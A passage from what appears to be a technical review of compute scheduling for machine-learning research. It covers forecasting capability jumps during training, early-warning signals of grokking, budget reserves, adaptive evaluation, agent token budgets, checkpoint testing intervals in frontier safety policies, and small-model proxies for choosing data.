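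Even a scheduler with a correct forecast of a jump can stop training a candidate too early if it looks only one step ahead. In an invented example, a candidate is certain to jump at some point between 1 and 1,000 increments. The jump adds 0.5 to the payoff, and each increment subtracts 0.0015. The jump's timing is log-uniform, so it is equally likely to come between 1 and 10 increments, 10 and 100, or 100 and 1,000.

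After t increments without a jump, the chance of a jump on the next increment is about 1 / (t × ln(1000/t)), and the expected improvement from that increment is half that chance. The last column of the table gives the value of continuing until the jump, which is 0.5 minus the expected penalty for waiting.

| Increments without a jump | Expected improvement from the next | Value of continuing to the jump |
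|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0103 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 0.0022 | 0.06 |
| 220 | 0.0015 | 0.06 |
| 368 | 0.0014 | 0.10 |
| 540 | 0.0015 | 0.19 |
| 900 | 0.0053 | 0.43 |

The one-step rule stops near t = 220, when the expected improvement falls to the cost of an increment. The average remaining wait is then 295 increments, which cost about 0.44, so continuing to the jump is still worth about 0.06. The expected improvement stays below the cost of an increment until about increment 540, then rises steeply as the deadline approaches.

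The two-step correction would not prevent the mistake, because the second increment isn't expected to be worth running either. A plan to continue for a limited time has a positive expected net value only if it extends about 550 increments ahead. But there is a 78% chance that the jump comes before increment 220, so at the start of the search the one-step rule loses only about 0.013 in expected value.

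All of this holds only if the jump is certain to come. If it never comes, waiting from increment 220 to increment 1,000 loses 1.17 and gains nothing. Continuing past increment 220 is worthwhile only if the developer is still at least 95% sure that the jump lies ahead. Since 220 flat increments are evidence against a jump, the developer would have to start out about 99% sure. Few real candidates justify that much confidence. Some of the smaller Pythia models never learned to copy, and the model trained on PREPEND puzzles never solved one.

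## Can a jump be anticipated, or a scheduler made robust to it?

Developers can anticipate some jumps because something inside the model, or a finer measurement of its answers, starts to change while the score is still flat. But most of the evidence comes from small models learning arithmetic, and in the most explicit count of false alarms, half of the runs that never jumped triggered a false alarm. Developers can also prepare for jumps without predicting them by reserving part of the budget for flat candidates. Under plausible assumptions, a 20% reserve is worthwhile if each flat candidate has about a 1% chance of a large jump.

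### Attention that moves during the plateau

In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) trained a transformer with one layer and one attention head on sequences of 16 numbers. The first output had to copy the first input, and each later output had to be the sum of two neighbouring inputs, modulo 17. The model soon learned to copy, but its loss then plateaued before suddenly falling.

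Each output depends on only one or two inputs, so the correct attention pattern is known. Gopalani and Hu measured the share of attention on the correct inputs. It rose gradually from near 0 to near 0.8 and was already rising between steps 50 and 150, when the loss was barely falling. Multiplying the attention on those inputs by 10 made the model learn sooner, and multiplying it by 0.2 or 0.5 prolonged the plateau. This fits the experiments by Baherwani and colleagues, in which patching attention patterns from a later checkpoint into an earlier one gave the earlier one most of the skill it lacked.

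A developer can't compute this share without already knowing the solution, but two other signals don't require that knowledge. Early in the plateau, about 80% of the model's outputs were the same as the next one, and its internal representations of different outputs were almost parallel. Both signals began to fade before the loss dropped. Measuring them takes little compute, since it requires only the model's outputs and internal activity on a batch of examples. But the right way to measure repetition depends on the task. When the model had to produce running totals, it rarely repeated a token immediately, and the repetition showed only in how few different tokens it used.

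Language models go through a similar phase, but very early. In a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, the average similarity between representations fell from 0.93 at step 150 to 0.43 at step 600. A sign that has largely faded by step 600 is of little use for predicting a skill that appears many thousands of steps later. Gopalani and Hu also don't report a false-alarm rate. Measuring one would require runs where the signs fade but no improvement follows.

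### Curvature before grokking

Xu (2026), in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, used a signal that requires no knowledge of the solution. Take two small batches of training data, A and B. Update the model on A and then B, go back, and update it on B and then A. If the loss surface has no curvature at that point, both orders lead to the same weights. The measure is the distance between the two results, scaled by the sizes of the updates:

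D = ‖θ_AB − θ_BA‖ / (‖ηg_A‖ × ‖ηg_B‖)

Here θ_AB is the set of weights after A and then B, g_A and g_B are the gradients on the two batches, and η is the step size.

Xu trained transformers with about 290,000 weights on six arithmetic operations modulo 97, with three seeds each. The transformers grokked four of the operations. In all 12 of those runs, the measure rose above 10 times its early level before test accuracy reached 90%. The lead ranged from 600 to 1,600 steps and averaged 1,117, or about 38% of the time to grokking.

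The lead varied with the learning rate, from 24% of that time at a rate of 0.003 to 95% at 0.00003. A longer lead isn't necessarily more useful to a scheduler, because the scheduler has to continue the run until the jump, which at the lowest rate came about 128,000 steps after the warning.

The signal also appears when no jump is coming. On the two operations where grokking never occurred, curvature grew to between 30 and 50 times its early level. In every run that grokked, it eventually grew more than 500-fold, but the two groups' curves overlap early on, so they can be separated only in hindsight. Runs without weight decay showed similar growth and didn't generalise either. Xu concludes that growing curvature is necessary for grokking but doesn't predict whether it will happen.

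Each curvature measurement takes the median of nine samples, and each sample requires four gradient calculations. If a developer measured curvature every 100 steps, these 36 calculations would add about 36% to training compute.

The same paper also describes a signal that takes less compute and is based on the weight updates. Before grokking, successive updates concentrate in fewer directions, and a gap between two measures of their spread shrinks. The gap declined in all 12 grokking runs and in one of 12 matched runs without weight decay. *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning* (2026) reports a similar count, with one exception among 24 controls, but the exception is in a different control group. Both papers calculate the size of the decline from values at or after the jump, so these counts don't measure how well the signal predicts the jump.

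*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) compares grokking runs, which follow a distinctive path, with controls trained without weight decay, which stay near their starting point. But a developer already knows whether weight decay is on. A harder and more useful test is to separate runs that will jump from runs with the same settings that won't.

The proposal with the lowest overhead uses only the training loss and adds almost no compute. *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens* (2023) conjectures that oscillations in the early loss can indicate later grokking. Its accompanying blog post compares the oscillations in the first 400 steps with validation accuracy after 10,000 steps, and shows similar patterns across learning rates and weight decay settings. The post gives no threshold or false-alarm rate. The learning rate affects both the oscillations and the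 accuracy, so it could explain some of the similarity.

### Counting false alarms

In *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026) report missed jumps, false alarms and lead times together. They tracked the probabilities that a model gave to the correct answers on 100 training examples. They then fitted a linear rule to how the distribution of those probabilities changed over each short window of training. The signal is the error of that fit, which rises when training departs from a steady pattern. It requires labelled examples but no knowledge of how the model will solve the task.

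Their chosen alarm goes off when the error exceeds 10 times the run's own baseline in two consecutive windows. They tested it on modular addition with new seeds, on five runs that grokked and 12 that didn't:

| Alarm threshold | Grokking runs caught | False alarms | Median lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times baseline, one window | 5 of 5 | 11 of 12 | 1,774 steps |
| 10 times baseline, two windows | 4 of 5 | 6 of 12 | 1,068 steps |
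| 20 times baseline, one window | 2 of 5 | 3 of 12 | not reported |

The 95% interval for the median lead runs from 142 to 2,426 steps. On another set of seeds, the same threshold caught no grokking runs and raised no false alarms, so a developer couldn't rely on it without recalibration.

Wang and colleagues also report that the signal ranks a grokking run above a non-grokking one in about 93% of pairs. This seems much better than the results in the table and is hard to reconcile with them. If the figure counted only early alarms, it could be at most 85%, given the first and third rows. It probably also counts signals that came after the jump, which a scheduler can't use.

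An alarm with these error rates provides little information. If 10% of flat candidates will eventually jump, an alarm raises the probability that a given candidate will jump to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.45), or 15%. If only 1% will jump, it raises the probability to 1.6%.

### Success rates of one in 100,000

A developer can also look for progress in the answers themselves. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes PassUntil, a method that samples answers to a question until a fixed number r are correct. If that takes K samples, the estimated success rate is r/K. The paper uses an r of 1 or 2 and limits sampling to about 100,000 answers.

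The method requires a way to check answers, but not knowledge of how a model could produce them. It takes many samples when success is rare. At a success rate of 0.01%, finding one correct answer takes 10,000 samples on average, so a test of 100 such questions takes a million. The estimate is also biased upwards. If sampling stops at the first correct answer (r = 1) and the true rate is 0.01%, the average of 1/K, where K is the number of samples drawn, is about 0.09%. Dividing the total number of correct answers by the total number of samples gives a much more accurate estimate when the questions are about equally hard.

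Hu and colleagues trained models with 0.03 to 1.5 billion parameters and used the results to predict the success rate of a 2.4-billion-parameter model. They expected the rate to follow exp(−cN^(−α)), where N is the number of parameters and c and α are constants. On one set of coding results, they predicted 5.987% and the model scored 5.990%. The other three predictions were off by about 2%, 3% and 19% of the true rate. These are still good forecasts for tasks on which the small models would score close to zero in a standard test.

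PassUntil did not make every task predictable. On five of eight tasks built around unusual patterns, the success rate rose faster with model size than the formula allows. On the other three, one or two of the smallest models produced no correct answers even in 100,000 samples. Hu and colleagues fit the faster curves afterwards by assuming that two mechanisms inside the model compete, but they don't claim to predict such curves in advance. PassUntil also doesn't work for multiple-choice tests, where guessing hides small improvements.

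The experiments compare models of different sizes, but a scheduler could apply the method to successive checkpoints of one run. It would be particularly useful before reinforcement learning because it can distinguish a very low success rate from zero. A low but positive rate doesn't guarantee a jump, and Hu and colleagues didn't measure how often such a rate stays low.

### Fine-tuning to bring the jump forward

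Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that a short period of training on a task makes the ability appear in weaker models, and that more task data makes it appear earlier still. They used this shift to estimate when the ability would appear without such training. In outline:

1. Take several checkpoints from a pretraining run that still performs at chance.
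2. Fine-tune copies of each one on different amounts of task data.
3. For each amount, find the pretraining loss at which performance starts to rise.
4. Fit a curve to those losses and extend it down to the few examples that would fit in a prompt.

The curve is E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C, where D is the amount of task data, E is the pretraining loss at which performance starts to rise, and k, α and C are fitted constants. This method suits a partial-run scheduler because the checkpoints can all come from a single paused run.

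Snell and colleagues tested the method on four benchmarks with OpenLLaMA, a public family of language models. Using only checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter model, they predicted the starting point to within 0.1 nats of pretraining loss on all four. They then removed the later checkpoints to see how early they could predict the rise. On MMLU they could do so from models with 4.3 times less compute, and on grade-school maths from models with 3.9 times less, but on the other two benchmarks the figures were only 2.3 and 1.9. One of the maths predictions failed even though an earlier one had succeeded.

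A margin of 0.1 nats can represent a lot of compute. In a separate forecast for a hard coding benchmark, Snell and colleagues placed the rise about 0.15 nats beyond the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 model, which they estimated was equivalent to a model with about 325 billion parameters. At that scale, an error of 0.1 nats would change the model size by a factor of roughly 2.5 to 3. They had no model large enough to check this forecast.

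Their most relevant result for a scheduler comes from comparing two versions of OpenLLaMA trained on different data. The method correctly predicted, from small models that still scored at chance, that the second version would leave the plateau first on MMLU.

The developer needs questions with known answers for fine-tuning and must do many fine-tuning runs per candidate, though some predictions remained accurate with far fewer runs. The false-alarm rate is unknown because larger models were already known to succeed on all four test benchmarks. The formula always gives a loss at which the ability should appear, so it can imply that a run will never gain the ability only by giving a loss that the run can't reach.

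### Surrogates that allow for a jump

If no early signal is available, the surrogate could at least allow for a jump. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, join several power laws with smooth breaks:

y = a + b·x^(−c₀) × ∏ (1 + (x/dᵢ)^(1/fᵢ))^(−cᵢfᵢ)

Here y is the error or loss, x is the amount of training or scale, and a is the limit that y approaches. The constants b and c₀ describe the first segment. Each break has a location dᵢ, a change in slope cᵢ and a width fᵢ. A smaller width makes the break sharper. Setting c₀ to zero produces a flat start at chance level.

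This formula extrapolated better than four simpler ones on 69% of image tasks and 75% of language tasks. The next best formula won on 14% and 10%. But an upcoming break leaves almost no trace in the earlier data. With a width of 0.1 and a slope change of 2, a curve that starts flat has moved only 0.02% of the distance to its limit when it is halfway to the break. No fit could find the break from such a small change, so the formula can't predict candidate D's jump from the plateau, though it can describe the curve well once the jump has happened.

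A prior can give some probability to breaks that haven't appeared yet. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) presents NSL-PFN, a network trained on 1.6 million synthetic curves, many with one to three breaks. On real curves that get worse before they improve again, its typical error was less than half that of LC-PFN. Allowing for breaks also helped on image tasks and on a large collection of language-model curves.

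However, Lee and colleagues did not train the network to predict a break before it happens. When a synthetic curve consists of several falling segments, the network has to forecast only from within the last one. They chose this because almost anything could happen at a break, and allowing for that would make every forecast too uncertain. Some of the synthetic curves without breaks can start flat and fall later, but a typical one, with the median parameters, follows a/(a + x), which falls fastest at the start.

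A heavy-tailed prior assigns more probability to extreme changes. Candidate D's jump was 43 standard deviations from the freeze-thaw kernel's prediction. Replacing the normal distribution with a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom and the same scale would increase the probability of such a rise to about 1 in 70,000. The surrogate could then fit a jump after it happened, but the scheduler would still have almost no reason to continue a run in case one occurred.

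A change-point prior gives every curve some chance of starting a new trend at each increment. Suppose that 10% of flat candidates jump, at times spread evenly over 100 increments. After 50 flat increments, a candidate still has about a 5% chance of jumping. Even so, ifBO would rarely choose it, because ifBO trains the candidate most likely to beat its threshold, regardless of the size of the gain. It would first train a leader with a 30% chance of a tiny improvement. Making a scheduler robust to jumps therefore requires changing the choice rule as well as the surrogate.

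None of the works discussed so far tests a forecasting scheduler on curves chosen because they contain capability jumps. The closest evidence is LC-PFN's failure on NAS-Bench-201, where the curves had only mild inflection points. NSL-PFN's evaluation covered its forecasts and its choice of which point on a curve to measure next, but not whether it could divide a training budget among candidates.

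### Pausing and adding seeds

Pausing a run lets the developer return to it when new evidence appears, such as a jump in a similar design. This is the main benefit, since resuming saves only the training already done. If a scheduler pauses a candidate at epoch 9 of 81, resuming it avoids repeating 11% of a full run. Pausing also takes little storage. A checkpoint of a 1-billion-parameter model takes about 12 gigabytes, including the two extra numbers per weight that AdamW stores, so 81 of them take about 1 terabyte.

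Extra seeds help most when some seeds never jump, as with designs X and Y in the earlier example. They help less when every run needs a long preparation before it can jump. Suppose each run takes 20 increments to prepare and then waits another 20 on average, with the same chance of jumping at every moment. A single run then needs 40 increments on average. With four parallel runs, the first jump comes after about 25 increments per run, but the four runs together use 100.

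### Reserving a fifth of the compute

Suppose a developer has 40 candidates and 1,000 training increments, and a full run takes 50 increments. Every candidate gets 10, and the remaining 600 would normally go to the leaders. The developer sets aside 200 of those, or 20% of the total, for candidates whose learning curves are still flat. Each needs 40 more increments to finish, so the reserve can complete five of them.

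If no jump comes, the loss depends on how much the ordinary search would have gained from the compute taken from it. If each doubling of the search's budget raises the best score by 2 points, cutting the budget from 1,000 increments to 800 lowers the score by 2 × log₂(1.25), or 0.64 points.

Now suppose a candidate that jumps would finish 10 points above the best score from the full ordinary search. The reserve breaks even when the chance P of at least one such jump satisfies

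P × 10 = (1 − P) × 0.64,

which gives P = 6%. Spread over five independent candidates, that is a 1.2% chance each. The table gives the chance each flat candidate needs under other assumptions:

| Gain from doubling the ordinary budget | Jump wins by 2 points | Jump wins by 10 points | Jump wins by 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 1.5% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| 2 points | 5.4% | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| 5 points | 11% | 2.9% | 1.0% |

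A reserve is therefore most useful late in a search, when more compute barely improves the leaders, and on tasks where a jump would make a large difference. It is a poor use of compute while the leaders are still improving quickly. Hyperband's most cautious schedule is a similar hedge, but it spends its share of the compute on new random candidates instead of candidates whose learning curves are flat.

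Under FT-PFN's prior, a flat candidate has about a 0.1% chance of jumping, and the reserve in the main example would lose 0.6 points on average. Experiments on grokking would suggest a much higher chance, but researchers chose those tasks because jumps occur on them. A developer could estimate the rate from past searches, but would need many flat runs that had continued to the end. If 100 such runs had no jumps, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. Ruling out a rate of 1.2% with 95% confidence would take about 240 runs without a jump.

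Early-warning signals could help a scheduler choose which flat candidates to fund. If 1% of flat candidates jump, five chosen at random have a 4.9% chance of including at least one that jumps, which is below the 6% needed to make the reserve worthwhile. If all five had set off an alarm as accurate as the one Wang and colleagues chose, the chance would be 7.7%, which is just enough. This assumes that an alarm developed on modular addition works equally well on the developer's own task, which nobody has shown.

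## Can evaluation runs be paused and extrapolated too?

A developer can safely cut an evaluation short by asking a random sample of its questions, because the model doesn't change between questions. Other ways of saving compute are riskier. An agent that gets only part of its token budget may score zero on tasks it could finish with more tokens. A model tested at only a few training checkpoints may have a new capability for a long time before anyone notices.

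### Asking fewer questions

If the questions come in random order, a model's score on the first 200 is an unbiased estimate of its score on the whole test. If the model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way.

Suppose model A answers 140 of 200 questions correctly and model B answers 110. A's interval runs from 64% to 76% and B's from 48% to 62%. B's interval lies entirely below A's, so the developer can drop B.

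If B had answered 124 correctly, its interval would reach 69% and overlap with A's. But both models answered the same questions, so the developer can look at the ones that only one model got right. If A alone was right on 30 questions and B alone on 14, A leads by 8 points, with an interval from 1.6 to 14.4. Treating the two scores as independent samples would give an interval from −1.3 to 17.3, which includes zero and so wouldn't show which model is better.

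A developer who checks the intervals after every question will make more mistakes than expected from 95% intervals, because each check is another chance for an unlucky streak to eliminate a good model. Frequent checks need wider intervals. A sample can also miss rare successes. For example, a model that can solve 1% of the questions has a 13% chance of solving none of 200.

Choosing which of many models to test next is a classic bandit problem, not a rising one. Each model is an arm, and each question is a pull.

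Zhou, Belardi and colleagues (2024), in *On Speeding Up Language Model Evaluation*, used a rule called UCB-E. It gives the next question to the model with the highest value of

average score so far + √(a/n),

where n is the number of questions the model has answered and a is a constant, which they set to 1. A model with 55% after 25 questions gets 0.55 + 0.20 = 0.75. A leader with 70% after 100 questions gets 0.80, so the leader goes next. A model that is truly 15 points worse than the leader needs about 1/0.15² = 44 questions before the rule loses interest in it, and one that is 5 points worse needs 400.

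On a test with 153 models and 805 questions, the rule reliably found the best model after 8% of the possible evaluations, whereas methods that spread the questions evenly needed 80% to 90%. The rule saved less when the top candidates had similar scores, which is common when the candidates are different prompts for one model. The hardest of the six datasets took more than 20% of the possible evaluations. On such datasets, a second method saved about another 10% of the possible evaluations by using the similarity between questions to predict missing answers.

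Zhou and colleagues also prove that, with T evaluations of m models, the chance of choosing the best model is at least 1 − 2Tm·exp(−(T − m)/(18H)), where H is the sum of 1/gap² over all the other models. On all six datasets this bound is below zero even for a full evaluation, so it guarantees nothing, and only the experiments support the method.

Random order matters because adaptive testing gives some models more questions than others. If the hard questions come first, a model dropped early is scored only on those, and its average is unfairly low. Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking*, correct for this by treating each score as the sum of the model's quality, the question's difficulty and noise. They estimate quality and difficulty from the scores observed so far, fill in the missing scores, and compare all the models on the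 same questions.

### Cutting an agent's budget

An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line. Its budget is usually a number of tokens, including both what it reads and what it writes. If a task takes at least 30 million tokens, the success rate is zero at every smaller budget. A plot of success rate against budget therefore has a plateau and then a jump, even though the model doesn't change.

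The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a task like this, a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. AISI also found, across 289 cyber and software tasks, that the fewest tokens used in a successful run on each task rose roughly in line with the time a skilled human would take, from millions for an hour's work to billions for a week's. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first.

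As with training curves, averaging over many tasks makes the curve much smoother. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate, and about 8% of tasks could be solved only with 10 to 50 million tokens. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes the same log-linear pattern for seven models on two simulated networks, with no plateau up to 100 million tokens.

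A straight line on a logarithmic scale can be extrapolated only over a limited range, because it has to bend before it reaches 100% and it starts only at some minimum number of tokens. In AISI's illustration, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. The success rate rises 5.4 percentage points per doubling of tokens, so the same line reaches zero at about 1 million tokens. A developer who stopped there would see no successes to extrapolate from. AISI still lists it as an open question whether runs with few tokens can predict runs with many.

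The most systematic measurements come from *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). It compares the budget that published evaluations typically use with a larger one on five benchmarks, averaging over six models. The last column of the table gives the gains converted to a common scale.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold rise |
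|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

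McFadyen and colleagues say that both software benchmarks have little headroom beyond typical budgets. For TerminalBench, this seems to be mostly because the larger budget was only 1.4 times the typical one. TerminalBench's gain per tenfold increase in budget is close to FrontierMath's, and all six models were still improving when the budget ran out.

They count a curve as flat if, over the last doubling of the budget, the score rises at a rate of less than 1 point per tenfold increase in budget. On a small benchmark, this test is very sensitive to luck. FrontierMath had 12 problems with five runs each, so a single late success would raise the measured rate from zero to 5.5. The rule also has the same weakness as the forecasts for training runs. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, points out that stopping where the curve flattens assumes the curve is concave.

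An agent that fails after running out of tokens would not necessarily have succeeded with more. In a testing exercise reported in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model hit its token limit in about 81% of its failures on a cybersecurity benchmark, but a much larger budget hardly improved its success rate. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that on a defensive security benchmark, agents often spent extra money on more searches after they had already missed the crucial detail.

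One proposed stopping rule is based on the cost per success, meaning the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. AISI and Irregular, a security company, expect this figure to fall and then rise as the budget grows, and suggest looking for its lowest point. The budget at that point can be far smaller than the one needed to show what a model can do. Suppose a model can solve 20 of 100 tasks with 1 million tokens each and another 40 with 30 million each, but can't solve the rest. Raising the limit from 1 million to 30 million tokens per task triples the number of successes, but the rule would favor the lower limit because the average rises from 5 million to about 40 million tokens per success. AISI plotted its curves only for difficult tasks, which makes stopping too early less likely.

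Researchers derive most of these curves from long runs. They note when each run first succeeded and count how many had succeeded by each smaller budget. This takes far less compute than separate runs at every budget, but METR warns that the two methods are equivalent only if agents don't plan ahead. An agent that knows it has a day may work differently from one that knows it has a week.

### Continuing a run or starting another

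Pausing an agent is straightforward if the evaluator saves the conversation along with the files and programs the agent was working on. In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) resumed any session that ended before it had used 100 million tokens. They tested four agents on 14 open-ended problems, such as packing shapes tightly, where every submission gets a numerical score and partial progress is visible.

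They asked whether to continue a session or start a fresh one. They compared the best submissions at different budgets using Elo ratings, the chess system in which a 400-point lead means ten wins for every loss. Suppose one side makes n independent attempts and the other makes m. The best of all n + m attempts is equally likely to be any of them, so the first side wins with probability n/(n + m). Those odds of n to m correspond to a lead of 400 × log₁₀(n/m). Independent attempts therefore gain exactly 400 points for every tenfold rise in tokens, whatever the task.

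Several agents gained faster than this early in a session, but all gained more slowly by the end. Liu and colleagues propose ending a session at the last point where its rate of gain crosses 400. On one packing problem, splitting 100 million tokens into three sessions gave a rating 264 points higher than one long session did and 355 points higher than ten short ones did.

However, an evaluator can't recognise the last crossing when it happens, because a session whose gains have dropped below the line may speed up again. The rule therefore relies on complete curves from earlier sessions. McFadyen and colleagues also found that splitting the budget helped least on tasks where the agent builds something up in a persistent environment. A new attempt at such a task has to redo the preparation.

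### Forecasting success over many attempts

Independent attempts at the same task don't build up hidden progress, since each succeeds with the same probability p. Pass@k, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts, is the average of 1 − (1 − p)^k over all tasks. It often rises smoothly with k, but its value for many attempts may be hard to predict from a few.

Suppose a model gets one attempt at each task and solves 10% of them. It might have a 10% chance on every task, or it might always solve a tenth of the tasks and never solve the others. With ten attempts per task, it would solve 65% in the first case and still 10% in the second. A second attempt at each task would help tell the two cases apart, but adding more tasks wouldn't.

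*What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) generalises this point. With n attempts per task, the results determine only the averages of p, p² and so on up to pⁿ, where p is the chance of solving a task in one attempt. This holds however many tasks there are. A range of forecasts for more than n attempts fits the same data, and choosing among them requires an assumption about how difficulty varies across tasks.

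The hardest tasks matter most when extrapolating to more attempts. Ten attempts can barely distinguish a task with a 0.1% success rate from one with a success rate of zero, but 5,000 attempts would almost certainly solve the former. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) shows that if the number of tasks with success rates near zero follows a power law, the share still unsolved after k attempts eventually does too, falling in proportion to k^(−α). With α = 0.5, making 100 times as many attempts leaves a tenth as many tasks unsolved.

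Fitting such a law too early gives badly wrong forecasts. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the unsolved share can be a sum of two power laws, one of which dominates at first and the other later. In an invented example, the unsolved share after k attempts is 0.8/k + 0.1/k^0.1. A single power law drawn through the values at 1 and 10 attempts predicts that 0.5% of tasks will remain unsolved after 1,000 attempts, but the true figure is 5%.

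### Testing at intervals during training

Evaluators can also save compute by testing only some of a training run's checkpoints. If they test whenever compute has risen r-fold, a capability that appears just after one test goes unnoticed until compute has grown by nearly another factor of r. Smaller steps shorten the delay but require more tests:

| Rise in compute between tests | Tests over a thousandfold rise | Share of compute by the next test that could follow an unnoticed jump |
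|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 5 | 75% |
| 2-fold | 10 | 50% |
| 1.5-fold | 17 | 33% |
| 1.1-fold | 72 | 9% |

In a 100-day run at a constant pace, tests at fourfold intervals might fall on days 6, 25 and 100. A jump on day 26 would then go unnoticed for 74 days.

If the developer saves checkpoints during training, it can find out afterwards when the jump happened. With 154 checkpoints, it first tests one near the middle. If the capability is there, it first appeared at that checkpoint or earlier. Otherwise it appeared later or not at all. Each test halves the remaining possibilities, so eight tests are enough. Baherwani and colleagues searched the Pythia checkpoints this way.

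The search works only if a capability never disappears once it has appeared. If one appears at checkpoint 40 and is gone by checkpoint 71, a test at checkpoint 77 won't detect it, and the search will continue at later checkpoints. Tests can also give wrong results. If each test had a 5% chance of error, there would be a 34% chance of at least one error in eight tests.

Safety policies have used intervals of this kind. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists the timing and frequency of evaluations as one element, with tests before deployment, during training and after deployment. Anthropic had an explicit rule, which Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* summarised in November 2025. It required full testing after a fourfold rise in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) or after six months of fine-tuning. This rule corresponds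 to the first row of the table.

That rule predates the third version of the policy, which Anthropic (2026) released in February, so it may no longer apply. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective from 8 July, covers the scope and timing of Risk Reports. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, dates from April and is organised around capability levels that could bring severe risks.

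OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is in its second version. In August 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was preparing another version. The same month, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced work on stronger monitoring and containment at every stage of training.

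When OpenAI introduced the second version, it called for evaluations that allow more frequent testing, because it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. A testing interval measured only in training compute would miss these improvements and the effect of a larger token budget. AISI estimated the length of cyber task, in human working time, that the best models could complete 80% of the time. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimate from about 2 hours to 14, with no further training.

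## How do developers and AI research agents choose among designs in practice?

Developers usually choose among designs for a large model by testing them on small ones, and AI research agents usually keep whatever scores best after a short run. In the largest public test of the small-model approach, results from small models correctly ranked about 80% of pairs of training datasets, using about 2% of the full-size compute. But small models and short runs can't show abilities that appear only at larger scale or later in training. Agents also often waste compute by continuing to train candidates that their own results have already ruled out.

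### Small models as stand-ins

A developer preparing one very large pretraining run can't afford to start 25 versions of it and pause most of them. Developers usually train a small model with each candidate design instead, and assume that the design that does best would also do best at full size. Checking that assumption requires training the other designs at full size too, which developers rarely do.

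In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested, at a modest scale, how well small experiments predict which training data will work best for a larger model. They compared 25 corpora, or collections of training text, which differed in their sources and in how strictly they were filtered. On each corpus they trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three seeds, for 1,050 models in all. They ranked the corpora by the average accuracy of the 1-billion-parameter models on ten multiple-choice tests. They then calculated each smaller experiment's decision accuracy, which is the share of the 300 pairs of corpora that it ranked in the same order as the 1-billion-parameter models did, where guessing would score 50%.

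Ranking the 25 corpora by the scores of 150-million-parameter models correctly predicted which of two corpora would do better at 1 billion parameters in about 80% of pairs. Every model trained on 100 tokens per parameter, so compute grows with the square of model size, and each smaller run takes about 2% of the compute of a 1-billion-parameter run. Testing all 25 corpora at the smaller size therefore takes a little over half the compute of a single run at the larger size.

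Small-scale runs that rank one pair in five wrongly can still pick a good corpus, because most mistakes are between corpora of similar quality. If the small-scale and large-scale scores follow a joint normal distribution, a decision accuracy of 80% corresponds to a correlation of sin(0.3π), or 0.81. At large scale, the corpus that won at small scale then has, on average, 81% of the best corpus's lead over the average corpus. At a decision accuracy of 65%, it would have 45% of that lead.

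Some of the apparent mistakes may also come from noise in the target. Two 1-billion-parameter runs on the same corpus can easily differ by a point or two on a single test, and averaging over three seeds doesn't remove all of that variation.

One result is that an unfinished run of a larger model predicted the target ranking about as well as a finished run of a smaller model that used the same compute. A developer can therefore stop the larger model early without making a worse decision, and can still resume the run later.

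Extrapolation ought to help when one corpus improves faster with scale and overtakes another between the small size and the target. Ranking at a single size always gets such a pair wrong. Magnusson and colleagues tried eight extrapolation methods. The standard one fits two formulas for each corpus:

L(C) = A/C^α + E

Acc(L) = a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b

The first equation predicts loss L from compute C, and the second converts loss into accuracy. The other letters are fitted constants. The chosen corpus is the one with the highest predicted accuracy at the target size.

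None of the eight extrapolation methods gave better decisions than ranking at one size with the same compute. The scaling curves often seemed to cross, but Magnusson and colleagues found it hard to tell real crossings from noise. Extrapolation also needs runs at several sizes, which leaves less compute for the largest and most informative run. Simple rules similarly matched forecasting schedulers in the earlier comparisons. However, this result covers only one ratio of tokens to parameters and a target far smaller than current frontier models.

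### When the small models can't do the task

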